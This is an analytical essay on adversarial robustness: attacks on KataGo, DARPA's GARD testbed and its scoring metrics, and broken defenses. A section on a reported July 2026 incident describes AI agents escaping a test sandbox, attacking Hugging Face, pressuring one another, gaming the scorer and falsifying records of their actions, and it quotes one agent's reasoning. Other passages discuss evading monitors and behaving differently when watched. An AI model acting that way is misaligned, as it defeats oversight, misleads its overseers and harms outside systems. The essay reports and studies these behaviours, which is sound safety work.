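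The clearest example is the nine-round defense, whose final program lost only a low single-digit percentage of games to adversaries it had trained against. The newly trained adversary had never played any of the intermediate versions and used less than 5 percent of the program's computation, yet it found another form of the cyclic attack. To a human player, the different rings are the same trick and about equally easy to avoid, but the program seems to have learned to avoid only particular rings.

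Tseng and colleagues also replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently. The new program reached professional strength, but cyclic attacks beat it too. The researchers suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only against itself is unlikely to explore positions that neither side would choose.

These results count heavily against the hope that systems become robust simply by becoming more capable. They also matter for helper systems, since a helper whose weights stay fixed while a main system trains against it is in much the same position as the frozen KataGo. Defense may still be possible. More search nearly always lowered the adversary's win rate, and attacking defended networks took more computation for each point of win rate. Wang and colleagues thought that much more adversarial training might make KataGo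 impractical to exploit. The attacks also needed many practice games against an opponent that didn't change. A company that kept updating its reward model would be a harder target, although Gleave worried that a main system might find new errors faster than people could correct them.

### Doubts about putting robustness first

Gleave accepted all of this, but adversarial robustness was still not his first choice for new research. He thought the field had already given it a lot of attention and made modest progress. He was more excited by what he called fault-tolerant alignment, methods that work even when some of the models involved can be fooled. He based this choice on where he thought extra effort would do the most good, and a big advance in defenses could reverse it.

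Gleave also set a low bar for calling the problem solved, which was that nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. He would tolerate attackers who could permanently trick a system into giving them 10 percent more resources in a trade. He wrote that an aligned main system that outsiders can fool "would not necessarily pose a danger", especially if it could improve itself. GARD was mostly about main systems that outsiders can fool. Failing to detect a hidden truck could lose a battle, but by Gleave's standard it would rarely mean the problem was unsolved.

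The argument about aims goes further, because it would hold even if someone found a perfect defense. Its main premise comes from Hendrycks and colleagues, though they listed robustness and alignment side by side without ranking them. They warned that the objective developers write down may differ from the one the system pursues in practice. For example, a system that breaks a large task into smaller goals may pursue those goals at the expense of the task.

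Suppose an agent has learned to satisfy whoever checks its work, which isn't quite the same as doing the work. Adversarial training can't fix this, because it only corrects wrong outputs. While someone is checking, the agent gives the correct answer, even when an attacker tampers with the input, so the training loss is low and there is nothing to correct. If the agent later works unsupervised, robustness only makes it harder for outsiders to distract the agent from the wrong goal. Robustness might also make the agent harder for testers to fool, which matters because one way to test an agent is to stage a situation and see what it does when it believes the situation is real.

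Hendrycks and colleagues thought future systems might behave differently when watched, without malice, because this earned more human approval. They pointed to simulated organisms that evolved to "play dead" under observation, and to Volkswagen cars built to cheat on emissions tests. Researchers sometimes plant a backdoor in a model as a stand-in for this kind of hidden aim.

People who care most about robustness have a good answer to part of the argument about aims. Developers need some way to discover a system's aims, and if they use another model to read its outputs or inspect its weights, that helper model may be exploitable too. Gleave thought this exploit would be difficult, because a system facing a single final check can't practice against it and may know little about how it works. Still, a system that understood it was being evaluated and had long-term objectives might have reason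 to try. Robustness therefore still matters, but more for monitors than for the systems they monitor, and defending a truck detector remains a fairly low priority.

Errors in a reward model can also give a system bad aims, so better reward models should remove one source of them. But a flawless reward model wouldn't guarantee good aims, since a system can score perfectly in training for reasons that stop holding afterwards. How much weight to give robustness depends largely on how often bad aims come from faulty rewards, which the Go experiments can't show.

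### The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face

Better evidence came from an accident in July 2026, when AI agents escaped their isolated environment during a cybersecurity test inside OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. On the same day, two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published their own account, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

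The test asked each agent to break into a piece of software through a particular flaw. Some of the tasks were impossible, and OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898. Agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to leave one another messages, and OpenAI found that 93 percent of the tasks they discussed were among those 198. About 1,200 agents took part, and about 700 of them went on to join the attack on Hugging Face. Most were trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could pass without doing the task as set.

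OpenAI blamed a combination of impossible tasks, models that kept working for a very long time, and messages between agents that drew them away from their goals. Its explanation doesn't include hostile inputs from an outsider. The messages were the closest thing to a hostile input in the incident. METR's team noted that agents may have taken requests from other agents as instructions, and some agents put heavy pressure on others to sacrifice their own tasks for the group. But the messages weren't disguised, and many of the agents that acted on them had recognized that the attack was out of bounds. One acknowledged this in its reasoning log and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." An agent with perfect resistance to adversarial examples could still have made the same decision.

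The agents did make hostile inputs themselves, which made them the adversary in the funders' terms. They prepared data files that caused Hugging Face's servers to malfunction, an attack on ordinary software of the kind GARD had excluded. They also worked on falsifying the records of their own actions to fool a check on how they had obtained their answers. OpenAI had never implemented this check, but the agents believed it existed because of how they read the paper that described the test. METR's team found small-scale falsification in about 7 percent of the agent records they examined.

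This fits the argument about aims fairly well. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) described the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", and CyberScoop reported the company's conclusion that alignment had failed as much as security had. METR's team found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which one did. One of the investigators called the incident "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

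The agents' aims were narrow, though. Most were trying to get a passing score, and some were also trying to help the other agents. When they discussed deception, they nearly always meant fooling the automatic scorer. The investigators found only rare and weak signs of an intention to fool people, and nobody found a long-hidden plan.

OpenAI's account of how the behavior arose also supports the people who worry about exploitable graders. The company reviewed the models' training and found that cheating had increased as training went on. One agent was asked to rebuild a software library without seeing the original. It found a hole in the setup, copied the original and received a reward, which made similar behavior more likely. Hendrycks and colleagues described this process in 2021, in which a system under training finds the errors in its measure of success. But the error here was a gap in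 access controls, which a more robust reward model would not have closed. Robustness would help directly with another form of cheating that OpenAI lists, persuading a reward model.

OpenAI also found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure in this test could fall by a factor of more than 100 when it put them in the software that surrounds ChatGPT and gave them its standard written instructions. The company called related experiments preliminary, and it has an obvious interest in showing that its products are safer than its experiments. If the result holds up, much of the behavior depended on the agents' situation, which would count against the idea that an aim is fixed inside a model.

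Both accounts have limits. OpenAI decided which dates were in scope and could remove confidential details from METR's report, although METR said that, except where it noted otherwise, nothing important to its conclusions was missing. The records were so long that the investigators had to delegate most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They could not rule out that it had misled them.

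### What a 90 percent success rate is worth

The three accounts differ most over how to value a defense that usually works. A drone may have only one chance to detect a truck. If a defended detector finds the truck nine times out of ten under attack, and an undefended one almost never does, the defense is clearly worth having, provided the attackers in the test were as good as those in the field.

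A reward model that resists 90 percent of attempts to fool it gives little protection during training, because training makes so many attempts. If each attempt has an independent 10 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds passes 99 percent after 44 attempts, and training reinforces the ones that succeed.

Repetition can help a defender whose monitor looks for bad aims. Suppose a harmful plan takes three steps and the monitor catches each with 90 percent probability. If one alarm is enough for people to stop the system, the plan has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting through. This assumes that the monitor's misses are independent. A capable system that found a blind spot could take all three steps inside it, just as the Go adversaries used the same weakness game after game. It also assumes that somebody acts on the alarm. On June 27, two weeks before the attack on Hugging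 Face, OpenAI's staff traced suspicious network activity to the same kind of test, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it.

| | Defense funders (GARD) | Alignment researchers worried about exploitable graders and monitors | Alignment researchers worried about a system's own aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the adversary? | An outsider who alters inputs or poisons training data, with limited access and computing power | The system under training, or the training process itself, with no hostile intent needed | The deployed system, acting on goals its developers didn't intend |
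| What is protected? | The correct output of a working model, such as a truck detector | The reward models and monitors that people use to train and check other systems | People's ability to direct and stop the system |
| What counts as success? | Defenses that hold against whole classes of attack in stated scenarios, or that make attacks much more costly | Graders that stay accurate while another system searches for their errors, or methods that tolerate the errors | A system that stays within its limits when it could get away with breaking them |
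| What is a 90% success rate worth? | A great deal, if the test attackers knew the defense and the undefended model does far worse | Little, if training can try again until it finds the other 10% | Nothing, if it measures only resistance to altered inputs; a lot, if it is a monitor's catch rate, its misses are independent and people act on alarms |

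## How GARD tested defenses: the testbed, the scenarios and the scoring

A defense that stops 90 percent of attacks in a test may stop far fewer in use if the testers chose weak attacks or wanted it to pass. DARPA guarded against biased testers by paying some organizations to build defenses and others to test them. Weak attacks were harder to avoid, partly because DARPA allowed the program to use only published attacks.

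### Who built and who tested

DARPA divided the defense side of GARD into theory and algorithms. Theory teams studied why models are vulnerable and had to write publishable papers in every phase, including at least one that considered a test scenario. They could choose whether to run their ideas on the testbed. Teams working on algorithms, which DARPA called the heart of the program, had to submit theirs for testing. One team could do both kinds of work. DARPA expected to fund several teams for defense but planned a single award for the testbed.

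The rule that no organization could win awards on both sides kept teams from grading their own work. But the testbed's builders still had a lot of influence over the scores, because they also had to program the baseline defenses that DARPA used for comparison.

Bruce Draper, GARD's program manager, told the Open Source Initiative that the program had about 15 partners. Companies did most of the testing work. Draper named IBM, the government research contractor MITRE, and Two Six Technologies, the Virginia company that built the testbed.

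DARPA scheduled a main evaluation toward the end of each phase and a less formal one near the middle. Each test in the first phase would involve a single sensor, such as one camera. The second phase would add multiple cameras or microphones, black-box attacks and backdoors. The third would add white-box attacks, mixed sensors and defenses that choose what data to gather.

The defense teams could help choose the scenarios, and DARPA promised them ample notice before each evaluation. This was fair to the teams, but real attackers give no notice, and teams could tune their defenses to scenarios they knew. GARD was meant to produce general defenses, so some surprise tests would have been useful.

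### Armory and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox

To run a test on Armory, Two Six's testbed, a tester writes a configuration file that names a dataset, a model, an attack and a defense. Armory then runs the test in a sealed software environment that works the same way on any computer, and saves the results. According to Ecosyste.ms' *armory-testbed*, which reproduces the project's own description, Two Six wrote all the attacks and defenses to a common standard so that testers could swap one for another. If a university claims that its defense stops patch attacks, a tester can try several by changing a few lines of the file, and another laboratory can repeat the test.

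The common standard comes from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a programming library that IBM had started before GARD. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) describes 18 evasion attacks and nine ways to harden a model against them, along with tools for detecting attacked inputs and poisoned data. The toolbox wraps a model so that an attack program can get the model's output for any input and, for white-box attacks, the gradient. The attack on the truck detector needs nothing else, so a programmer can write it once and use it on models built with different software.

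Only one of the 18 attacks produced a patch. Most of the others changed digital images directly, a type of attack that DARPA thought had received too much attention from researchers. Armory's developers therefore wrote custom patch attacks for several of their scenarios.

Draper said that the toolbox is for developers who want to build a robust system, and Armory is for groups that test systems, including ones their organization has bought. DARPA (2021) wanted to turn the toolbox into a "definitive standard". Two Six has since replaced the original testbed with a simpler library for general users, which Armory's developers built with money from DARPA and an Army contract.

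### A scenario with satellite pictures

An Armory scenario describes a job for the model, an attacker with a goal and limits, and a way to measure the damage. In Armory's *Scenarios*, the scenario closest to the drone and the truck uses xView, a set of satellite images labeled with 62 types of object. The model is a detector trained first on everyday photographs and then on xView. The set has about 59,000 training images and 19,000 test images, each between 300 and 500 pixels on a side.

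The attacker tries to stop the detector from finding objects by adding a patch of up to about 100 by 100 pixels. A patch of that size covers 11 percent of the smallest pictures and 4 percent of the largest. The attacker computes the patch in advance. One of the two standard attacks, masked PGD, is the gradient attack from the truck example, confined to the patch. The other, Robust DPatch, is designed to produce a patch that still works when its position and appearance change, so it imitates a physical attack better.

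The testers measure the detector by its mean average precision, which rises when it finds real objects and falls when it reports false ones. A perfect detector scores 1. Armory's developers published these results for 100 test pictures, using JPEG compression as the baseline defense:

| Attack | Patch size in pixels | Score with no defense | Score with JPEG compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.284 | 0.232 |
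| Masked PGD | 50 × 50 | 0.142 | 0.139 |
| Masked PGD | 100 × 100 | 0.076 | 0.092 |
| Robust DPatch | 50 × 50 | 0.193 | 0.184 |
| Robust DPatch | 100 × 100 | 0.173 | 0.165 |

JPEG compression discards fine detail in an image, and defenders hope that this removes some of the attacker's pattern. Here it lowered the detector's score by nearly a fifth when there was no attack and barely changed it when there was one. The detector was also mediocre to begin with, so few people would want to rely on it even if a defense undid all the damage from an attack.

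Other scenarios limit the attacker in other ways. An attack on a speech recognizer must be at least 20 decibels quieter than the speech. In a traffic-sign scenario, the attacker can put a trigger and a false label on between 1 and 30 percent of the training pictures of one type of sign. In a scenario for classifying overhead photographs, a patch can cover up to a quarter of the image. Changes spread across the whole image need only be subtle enough that a person glancing at it wouldn't notice anything obvious. Testers judge for themselves how large a change that permits, so two laboratories could reasonably choose different limits and get quite different scores.

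Limits on the attacker can also decide the result. In a simulated driving scenario, a small patch cut the score of a camera-only detector from 0.43 to 0.19, while a detector that also had depth readings fell only from 0.51 to 0.48. This is weaker evidence for combining sensors than the scores suggest, because the rules forbade the attacker from changing the depth readings and the developers ran the test on only ten images.

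### Photographs of printed patches

In the satellite scenario, the computer inserts the patch into a finished picture. For printed patches, GARD's testers used a set of photographs from MITRE. For *APRICOT*, Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) computed 60 patches, one round and one square for each combination of three detectors and ten everyday objects, such as an apple, a suitcase or a person. They printed the patches ten inches across and gave three to each of 20 volunteers, who photographed them with their phones in public places during the summer of 2019.

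The volunteers took 1,011 photographs, between 10 and 42 of each patch. The patch usually fills about 2 percent of the picture, and the card is bent in roughly a quarter of the photographs. Braunegg and colleagues set aside 138 photographs of six patches for developing defenses. The other 873, taken by different photographers, show the remaining 54 patches and are for testing.

These patches are meant to make a detector report an object that isn't there, rather than miss one that is. A self-driving car might, for example, brake because its detector reports a piece of cardboard as a person. When the researchers inserted the patches digitally and tested them on the detectors they were designed for, the detectors reported the intended object 23 to 50 percent of the time, compared with 3 to 17 percent in the photographs. The detectors more often reported some false object, usually not the intended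 one. This happened 70 to 89 percent of the time with the digital patches and 20 to 43 percent of the time in the photographs.

These low rates limit what the photographs can show about a defense, because a patch that fails in most pictures leaves little damage to undo. In the Armory scenario that uses these photographs, the undefended detector scored only 5.7 percent on the false objects that the attacker wanted it to report, so JPEG compression had little to prevent when it lowered the score to 4.6 percent.

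The photographs also can't change in response to a new defense. Braunegg and colleagues trained a patch detector on pictures with artificial patches pasted in, and at a lenient setting it reached an average precision of 0.94 on the real photographs. But a version trained on patches of random noise did just as well. The detectors had probably learned to notice bright, busy shapes, and an attacker could design a duller patch. The researchers warned that an attacker who knew how the detector worked could probably evade it. *Segment and Complete* (2021) made such defenses easier to build by supplying an exact outline of every patch, but it still used the same photographs.

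GARD's testers later had a more flexible collection, Dynamic APRICOT, with over 1,000 photographs of green screens in 15 scenes. The photographers recorded the lighting, so a tester can compute a patch against a particular defense and render it into the scene as if it were printed. In its 2021 announcement, DARPA said APRICOT let users "project things in 3D", which fits the dynamic version much better than the original. Patches computed with masked PGD made the detector report the intended object 99 percent of the time, whether or not it used JPEG compression. That is far above the rate for printed patches, so a rendered patch is probably a harder test than a printed one.

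### Two scores for a defense

DARPA wanted to compare defenses across very different tests, and it built two scores from four accuracy figures. $N$ is the model's accuracy with no attack and no defense, and $P$ is its accuracy under attack with no defense. $B$ is its accuracy under the same attack with an existing, baseline defense, and $M$ is its accuracy under attack with the new one. The Defense Figure of Merit (DFOM) and the Defense Improvement over Baseline Defense (DIBD) are

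$$\text{DFOM}=\frac{M-P}{N-P}\qquad\qquad \text{DIBD}=\frac{M-P}{B-P}$$

The DFOM is the share of the lost accuracy that the new defense recovers. A defense that recovers nothing scores 0, and one that completely undoes the attack scores 1. The DIBD is the new defense's gain divided by the baseline's gain, so a score above 1 is an improvement on existing methods.

Suppose a truck classifier is right 90 percent of the time, and an attack cuts this to 10 percent. With adversarial training, which DARPA suggested as a baseline, it gets 30 percent right under attack. A new defense raises this to 60 percent. Then

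$$\text{DFOM}=\frac{0.60-0.10}{0.90-0.10}=0.625\qquad\qquad \text{DIBD}=\frac{0.60-0.10}{0.30-0.10}=2.5$$

The new defense recovers five eighths of the lost accuracy, two and a half times as much as the baseline does.

DARPA also defined a simpler measure, $N-M$, the accuracy still lost with the defense in place, but warned that people could game it with a weak attack. If an attack lowers accuracy only from 90 to 85 percent and the defense does nothing, the gap is just 5 points, which looks excellent, while the DFOM is correctly 0. But dividing by $N-P$ doesn't help if an attack works well on the undefended model and badly on the defended one for reasons that a smarter attacker could get around.

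Neither score includes the defended model's accuracy when nobody is attacking it. If the new defense also lowered the truck classifier's ordinary accuracy from 90 to 60 percent, its scores would still be 0.625 and 2.5. A drone that meets a patched truck once a month would make more mistakes with this defense than without it. DARPA also planned to consider other factors, including false alarms, computing requirements, energy use and how much access the attack needed.

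### Goals that a perfect defense could miss

DARPA set goals for both scores in each phase. In the table, a "baseline limit" is a share of the lost accuracy. If the baseline defense recovers more than that share, even a perfect new defense misses the DIBD goal.

| Phase | Image goals, DFOM / DIBD | Sound and video goals, DFOM / DIBD | Baseline limit for images | Baseline limit for sound and video |
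|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (12 months) | 0.3 / 1.3 | 0.3 / 1.3 | 77% | 77% |
| 2 (18 months) | 0.7 / 2 | 0.7 / 10 | 50% | 10% |
| 3 (18 months) | 0.95 / 3 | 0.95 / 100 | 33% | 1% |

The defense in the example easily beats the image goals for phase 1. In phase 2 its DIBD is high enough but its DFOM is too low, because the classifier would need more than 66 percent accuracy under attack. It misses both goals in phase 3, which would require more than 86 percent, within four points of the classifier's accuracy with no attack. A goal this high limits how much ordinary accuracy a defense can give up, since a defended model will rarely do better under attack than without one.

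The baseline limits follow from the arithmetic. Dividing the top and bottom of the DIBD by $N-P$ gives

$$\text{DIBD}=\frac{(M-P)/(N-P)}{(B-P)/(N-P)}=\frac{\text{DFOM of the new defense}}{\text{DFOM of the baseline}}$$

The new defense's DFOM can't normally exceed 1, so the DIBD can pass 100 only if the baseline's DFOM is below 0.01, meaning the baseline recovers less than 1 percent of the lost accuracy. DARPA had found little published work on sound, and it may have expected existing defenses for sound and video to be close to useless. But meeting the final goal depends on the baseline staying that bad, which the team building the new defense doesn't control.

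Armory's published results show how often this would have been a problem. In one scenario, a model has to recognize human actions in videos, which it did correctly 92 percent of the time without an attack. The developers tested 15 combinations of attack and strength, with video compression as the baseline defense. Compression raised accuracy in ten combinations, where the best possible DIBD ranged from about 1.1 to 92. It lowered accuracy in two, which makes the DIBD of any useful defense negative, and changed nothing in the other three, where the formula divides by zero. Even a perfect defense would have missed the goal of 100 in every case. This was almost unavoidable with 100 test videos, because a DIBD of 100 would have required compression to increase the number of correctly classified videos by less than one.

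The image goals have the same weakness in a milder form. When a classifier of overhead photographs faced a change spread across the whole picture, its accuracy fell from 93 to 6 percent, and the baseline defense, JPEG compression, brought it back to 40 percent. The highest possible DIBD is therefore 0.87 divided by 0.34, or about 2.6, so even a perfect defense would miss the phase 3 goal of 3. Against the larger masked PGD patch in the satellite scenario, where compression barely helped, a perfect defense would score about 13. The DFOM is safer to compare across scenarios because a weak baseline can greatly inflate the DIBD. DARPA preferred the DIBD for these comparisons because the baseline was meant to account for how hard each scenario was.

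These examples use the simple compression defenses in Armory's documentation, but DARPA may have scored its teams against a different baseline. A stronger one, such as adversarial training, would often make the DIBD goals even harder to reach.

Because scores would vary with the choice of test inputs, DARPA asked for the full spread of results instead of a single average. It also wrote that the goals "must be in the 90th percentile" of the values from random samples. DARPA presumably meant that 90 percent of the samples should beat the goal. Read literally, though, the wording could let a defense pass while failing in most samples, because only the best tenth of samples exceed the 90th percentile.

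### Attacks tailored to a defense

Both scores depend on how strong the attacks were when the testers measured $M$. For example, a team might add a step to the truck detector that rounds each color value coarsely. Tiny changes to the picture then usually disappear in the rounding, so the gradient is zero and gives the standard attack no direction to move in. The detector looks robust, but an attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it when calculating the gradient, and will often find pictures that still fool the detector.

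By 2019 researchers had concluded that testing a defense without an adaptive attack like this one was nearly worthless. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) said that anyone proposing a defense must attempt such an attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), released the same month as DARPA's solicitation, explained why even the best existing attacks aren't enough. Their inventors tuned them against older defenses, so they may well fail against a new one for reasons that have little to do with its strength.

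DARPA's rule against new attacks seems to exclude adapting attacks to a particular defense. The testbed's builders could make a published attack work in the physical world or without access to the model, but DARPA didn't mention adapting one to a defense. If there were too few published attacks for a project, DARPA would renegotiate the work.

The testers seem to have read the rule loosely. Armory's scenario for overhead photographs, dated June 2020, already listed black-box, white-box and adaptive attacks. If GARD began in December 2019 as planned, this was during the first phase, long before DARPA's schedule called for white-box attacks. Most of the later scenarios list adaptive attacks too. The testers most likely counted an attack as published if its method had been published, even when they had to rework the attack for each defense.

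Armory's developers also wrote a short tutorial on three ways of doing this. A tester can write a custom attack, replace the gradient of a troublesome step with a more useful one, or attack a stand-in model that resembles the defended one but is easier to work with. For the rounding defense, the tester would replace the gradient. Defense teams had to submit their source code, so testers could study a finished defense before attacking it. Intel Labs and Georgia Tech published the code and model weights from their GARD submissions, so outsiders can attack those defenses too.

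Google Research supplied a self-study course for the same purpose. Students work out what is wrong with "test dummies", which are defenses that use common ideas and that Google's researchers know to be broken. Draper said in DARPA's 2021 announcement that he wanted researchers to understand how their ideas really work and avoid common mistakes. This makes sense only if DARPA expected teams to attack their own defenses, so the ban on new attacks probably didn't cover ordinary self-testing.

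Exercises of this kind are much easier than the real task. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), an AI agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, had a 75 percent success rate against 24 "homework-like" defenses but did far worse against defenses from real research. A person who has finished the course may likewise miss the flaw in a sophisticated new defense.

Experts miss such flaws too. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke all 13 defenses they examined, though each came from a leading conference and had already been tested with adaptive attacks. Armory's tutorial recommends their work to anyone who wants more than an introduction. An entry reading "adaptive attacks will be performed" is therefore weak evidence of a good test. The quality of the test depends on the attackers' skill and the time they spent on each defense, and Armory's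 scenario descriptions cover neither.

Some of Armory's baseline figures come from tests that weren't adaptive. For the classifier of overhead photographs, the developers altered the pictures to fool the undefended model, then tested them on the model with JPEG compression. An attacker who had planned for the compression would probably have pushed accuracy below 40 percent. This error raises $B$, which would make a new defense look worse, while the same shortcut in measuring $M$ would make it look better.

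*Obfuscated Gradients* recommends trying many attacks on each picture and counting the defense as successful only if it survives all of them. DARPA specified its targets "for a given attack", which could make a defense look stronger than it is. Suppose the new truck defense gets 60 pictures out of 100 right under each of two attacks, but only 40 of the pictures are right under both. Scoring each attack separately gives a DFOM of 0.625 both times. An attacker who can try both on each picture and keep whichever works reduces accuracy to 40 percent and the DFOM to 0.375.

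## Did GARD produce general defenses?

DARPA wanted defenses that would hold against broad categories of attack. There is no public evidence that GARD produced any, and little evidence that it failed. The program set numerical goals for each phase and tested its teams' defenses, but DARPA does not appear to have published the teams' scores or said which goals they met.

The scores probably exist. DARPA required each defense team to submit its test results and describe its algorithm's limits, and required the testbed team to report how the defenses performed. Testing also seems to have continued almost to the end of the program. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of armory-testbed*, Two Six released a version of Armory for the eighth evaluation in October 2023, which was month 47 of 48 if GARD started in December 2019 as planned.

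Even the full scores might not give a simple answer, because DARPA also planned to consider the type of attack and the cost of each defense.

DARPA's program page for GARD lists several public resources, including a testbed, a toolbox, a benchmark dataset and training materials, which DARPA credits to Two Six, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google Research. These mostly help people test defenses. The toolbox also contains defenses, but DARPA's list does not single out any of them as general.

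A convincing demonstration of general defenses would be a grid of results, with a row for each defense and a column for each attack. The worst result in a row matters most, because an attacker who can choose among attacks will pick the one that works best. DARPA planned to score teams on both their performance and the variety of attacks and scenarios they handled. Armory's developers published part of such a grid, but only for undefended models and simple baseline defenses such as compression.

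### One defense under two attacks

The baselines show what a general defense had to overcome, though they don't measure the funded teams' work. In one scenario, a detector uses camera images and depth readings to find objects in street scenes from CARLA, a driving simulator. Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations* gives the detector's mean average precision on 20 test images under two attacks, Robust DPatch and Adversarial Patch. The last column gives the DFOM, the share of the lost performance that a defense recovers.

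| Attack | Score with no attack | Under attack, no defense | Under attack, JPEG compression | DFOM of JPEG compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust DPatch | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Adversarial Patch | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.18 |

JPEG compression, the baseline that GARD's teams were supposed to improve on, would have beaten DARPA's phase 2 goal of 0.7 and come close to the final goal of 0.95 if tested only against Robust DPatch. Against the stronger attack, it recovers less than a fifth of the loss.

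The 0.89 is also sensitive to small changes. Robust DPatch lowered the detector's score by only nine points, so a one-point change in the defended score moves the DFOM by 0.11. On a separate set of 31 development images, the same defense scored 0.64 against Robust DPatch and 0.48 against Adversarial Patch. It again did better against Robust DPatch, but by a much smaller margin.

In later evaluations, the developers moved the simulated camera overhead, which is closer to the drone and the truck. For the seventh evaluation, Armory has results on two test sets of 25 pictures each. Judging by their names, one set is for patches that make the detector report false objects and the other is for patches that hide real ones.

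| Test set | Sensors | Attack | No attack | Under attack, no defense | Under attack, JPEG compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False objects | Camera | Robust DPatch | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| False objects | Camera | Adversarial Patch | 0.74 | 0.00 | – |
| False objects | Camera and depth | Robust DPatch | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| False objects | Camera and depth | Adversarial Patch | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
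| Hidden objects | Camera | Robust DPatch | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Hidden objects | Camera | Adversarial Patch | 0.74 | 0.01 | – |
| Hidden objects | Camera and depth | Robust DPatch | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Hidden objects | Camera and depth | Adversarial Patch | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

The choice of attack again affects the results most. On the hidden-object set, the camera-only detector keeps most of its score under Robust DPatch but almost none under Adversarial Patch. Compression helps in some cases and hurts in others. On the false-object set, it cuts the combined detector's score under Adversarial Patch from 0.20 to 0.05, so the drone would do better there with no defense.

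Under Adversarial Patch, the camera-only detector reports exactly 100 false objects per picture on the first test set and misses every real one. The round number suggests a limit on how many objects the detector can report. If so, the patch may not hide the truck, but instead fill the list with false reports and leave no room for it. A defender might remove that weakness by lengthening the list or discarding overlapping reports, and then wrongly conclude that the detector resists patches.

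Two cells are empty because the attack needs a gradient through the whole system, and the developers' version of JPEG compression did not provide one. An attacker could use the substitute gradient from Armory's tutorial instead. The missing results are therefore for the strongest attack against the baseline defense, and they would have been the most informative.

### Whether a second sensor helps

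In Armory's early baselines, combining camera and depth data gave better results, but the attacker wasn't allowed to change the depth readings. In later tests the attacker could shift them, usually by up to 3 meters. The combined detector still did better than the camera alone in every comparison in the table, and Robust DPatch barely affected its score. Adversarial Patch cut its score by about three quarters on one test set and a little over a quarter on the other.

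An earlier overhead test limited depth changes much more tightly, to 3 centimeters. The Adversarial Patch attack still cut the combined detector's score from 0.58 to 0.19, while the score for the camera alone fell from 0.60 to 0.04. The test used only 15 pictures, so the exact numbers mean little, but the second sensor clearly did not make the system safe.

The most discouraging result comes from a scenario in which a model classifies land from satellite data. The model receives an optical image and a radar image of the same place, and the attacker may alter only one. Without an attack, the model's accuracy was 58 percent. A patch over 5 percent of either image reduced accuracy to zero on 1,000 test cases, with or without compression. According to Armory, the developers trained a single network to merge the two images but did not train it to discount one when the two conflicted. Separate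 models that vote or check each other might do better. The attack was also digital, and placing a radar patch on real ground would be much harder.

Compression did no better in a speech recognition scenario than it had on still images. It increased the share of wrong words in all six comparisons where the attacker wanted any wrong transcript. The loudest version of one attack raised the error rate from 10 to 46 percent, and adding MP3 compression raised it to 53 percent.

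Armory's *CARLA MOT Baseline Evaluations* covers tracking several people at once. The score combines how well a system finds people with how well it keeps following the same person. An undefended tracker scored 0.55 without an attack and 0.48 under the Robust DPatch attack. Adding JPEG compression as a defense lowered the score to 0.42 even without an attack, so the defense did more damage than Robust DPatch. The Adversarial Patch attack lowered the undefended tracker's score to 0.32, almost entirely because the tracker found fewer people. It followed those it found almost as well as before.

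GARD's funded defenses may have done far better than compression. But the results make it harder to treat a single good score as a sign of generality, because the same defense can look excellent, useless or harmful depending on the attack and the sensors.

Before the sixth evaluation, Armory's developers also added scenarios for poisoned audio and for "sleeper agent" poisoning, which plants a backdoor. Before the seventh, they added poisoned training data for object detectors. The tests then covered a much wider range than the edited digital pictures DARPA had complained about in 2019.

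### Defenses that experts later broke

The best reason to doubt unpublished defenses is that researchers have broken published ones. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defenses they chose to test. They read each paper for possible weaknesses, studied the defense's source code, and built an attack around the weakness they suspected, rather than running a standard set of attacks.

The thirteen defenses were not GARD's work, and the study appeared in February 2020, about two months after the program's planned start, but the result is still a useful base rate. If the thirteen were a random sample of defenses from leading conferences, the result would be compatible with up to about one in five such defenses surviving a skilled attacker, because at that rate all thirteen would still fail about 5 percent of the time. However, the sample was not random, and the researchers found afterwards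 that some of the defenses failed in similar ways, so there were fewer than thirteen independent tests.

Tramèr and colleagues tested whether each defense's original evaluation was adequate. They did not claim that the underlying techniques were worthless, and thought some might improve robustness in another form. A defense with a reported accuracy of 60 percent under attack and a true accuracy of 20 percent may still be better than none, but its users would think they were safer than they are.

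Researchers continued to break defenses while GARD ran. *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (2023) describes an attack, developed with help from a large language model, on AI-Guardian, a defense that depends on a secret key made of a mask and a pattern. The attack first succeeded on 100 practice models, each with a different random key. On the models that AI-Guardian's developers had released, it reduced accuracy to zero and produced the attacker's chosen wrong answer 92 percent of the time.

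The attack could change each pixel by up to about 64 steps out of 255, compared with 4 in the truck example, so the result doesn't show how the defense would do against subtler changes. The defense was still poorly tested, because the original evaluation made a mistake that a published checklist warns against. *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* says that hundreds of new defenses appear every year and that prestigious conferences had accepted similarly broken ones before. Few people have time to attack so many, so determined experts have probably never tried to break most published defenses.

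GARD's separate testers gave some protection against this problem, whereas academic researchers usually test their own defenses. But the quality of GARD's tests would be much easier to judge if outsiders could see the scores and try to lower them. Outsiders can attack the defenses that Intel Labs and Georgia Tech published, but without the official scores they can't tell whether GARD's testers had already broken those defenses.

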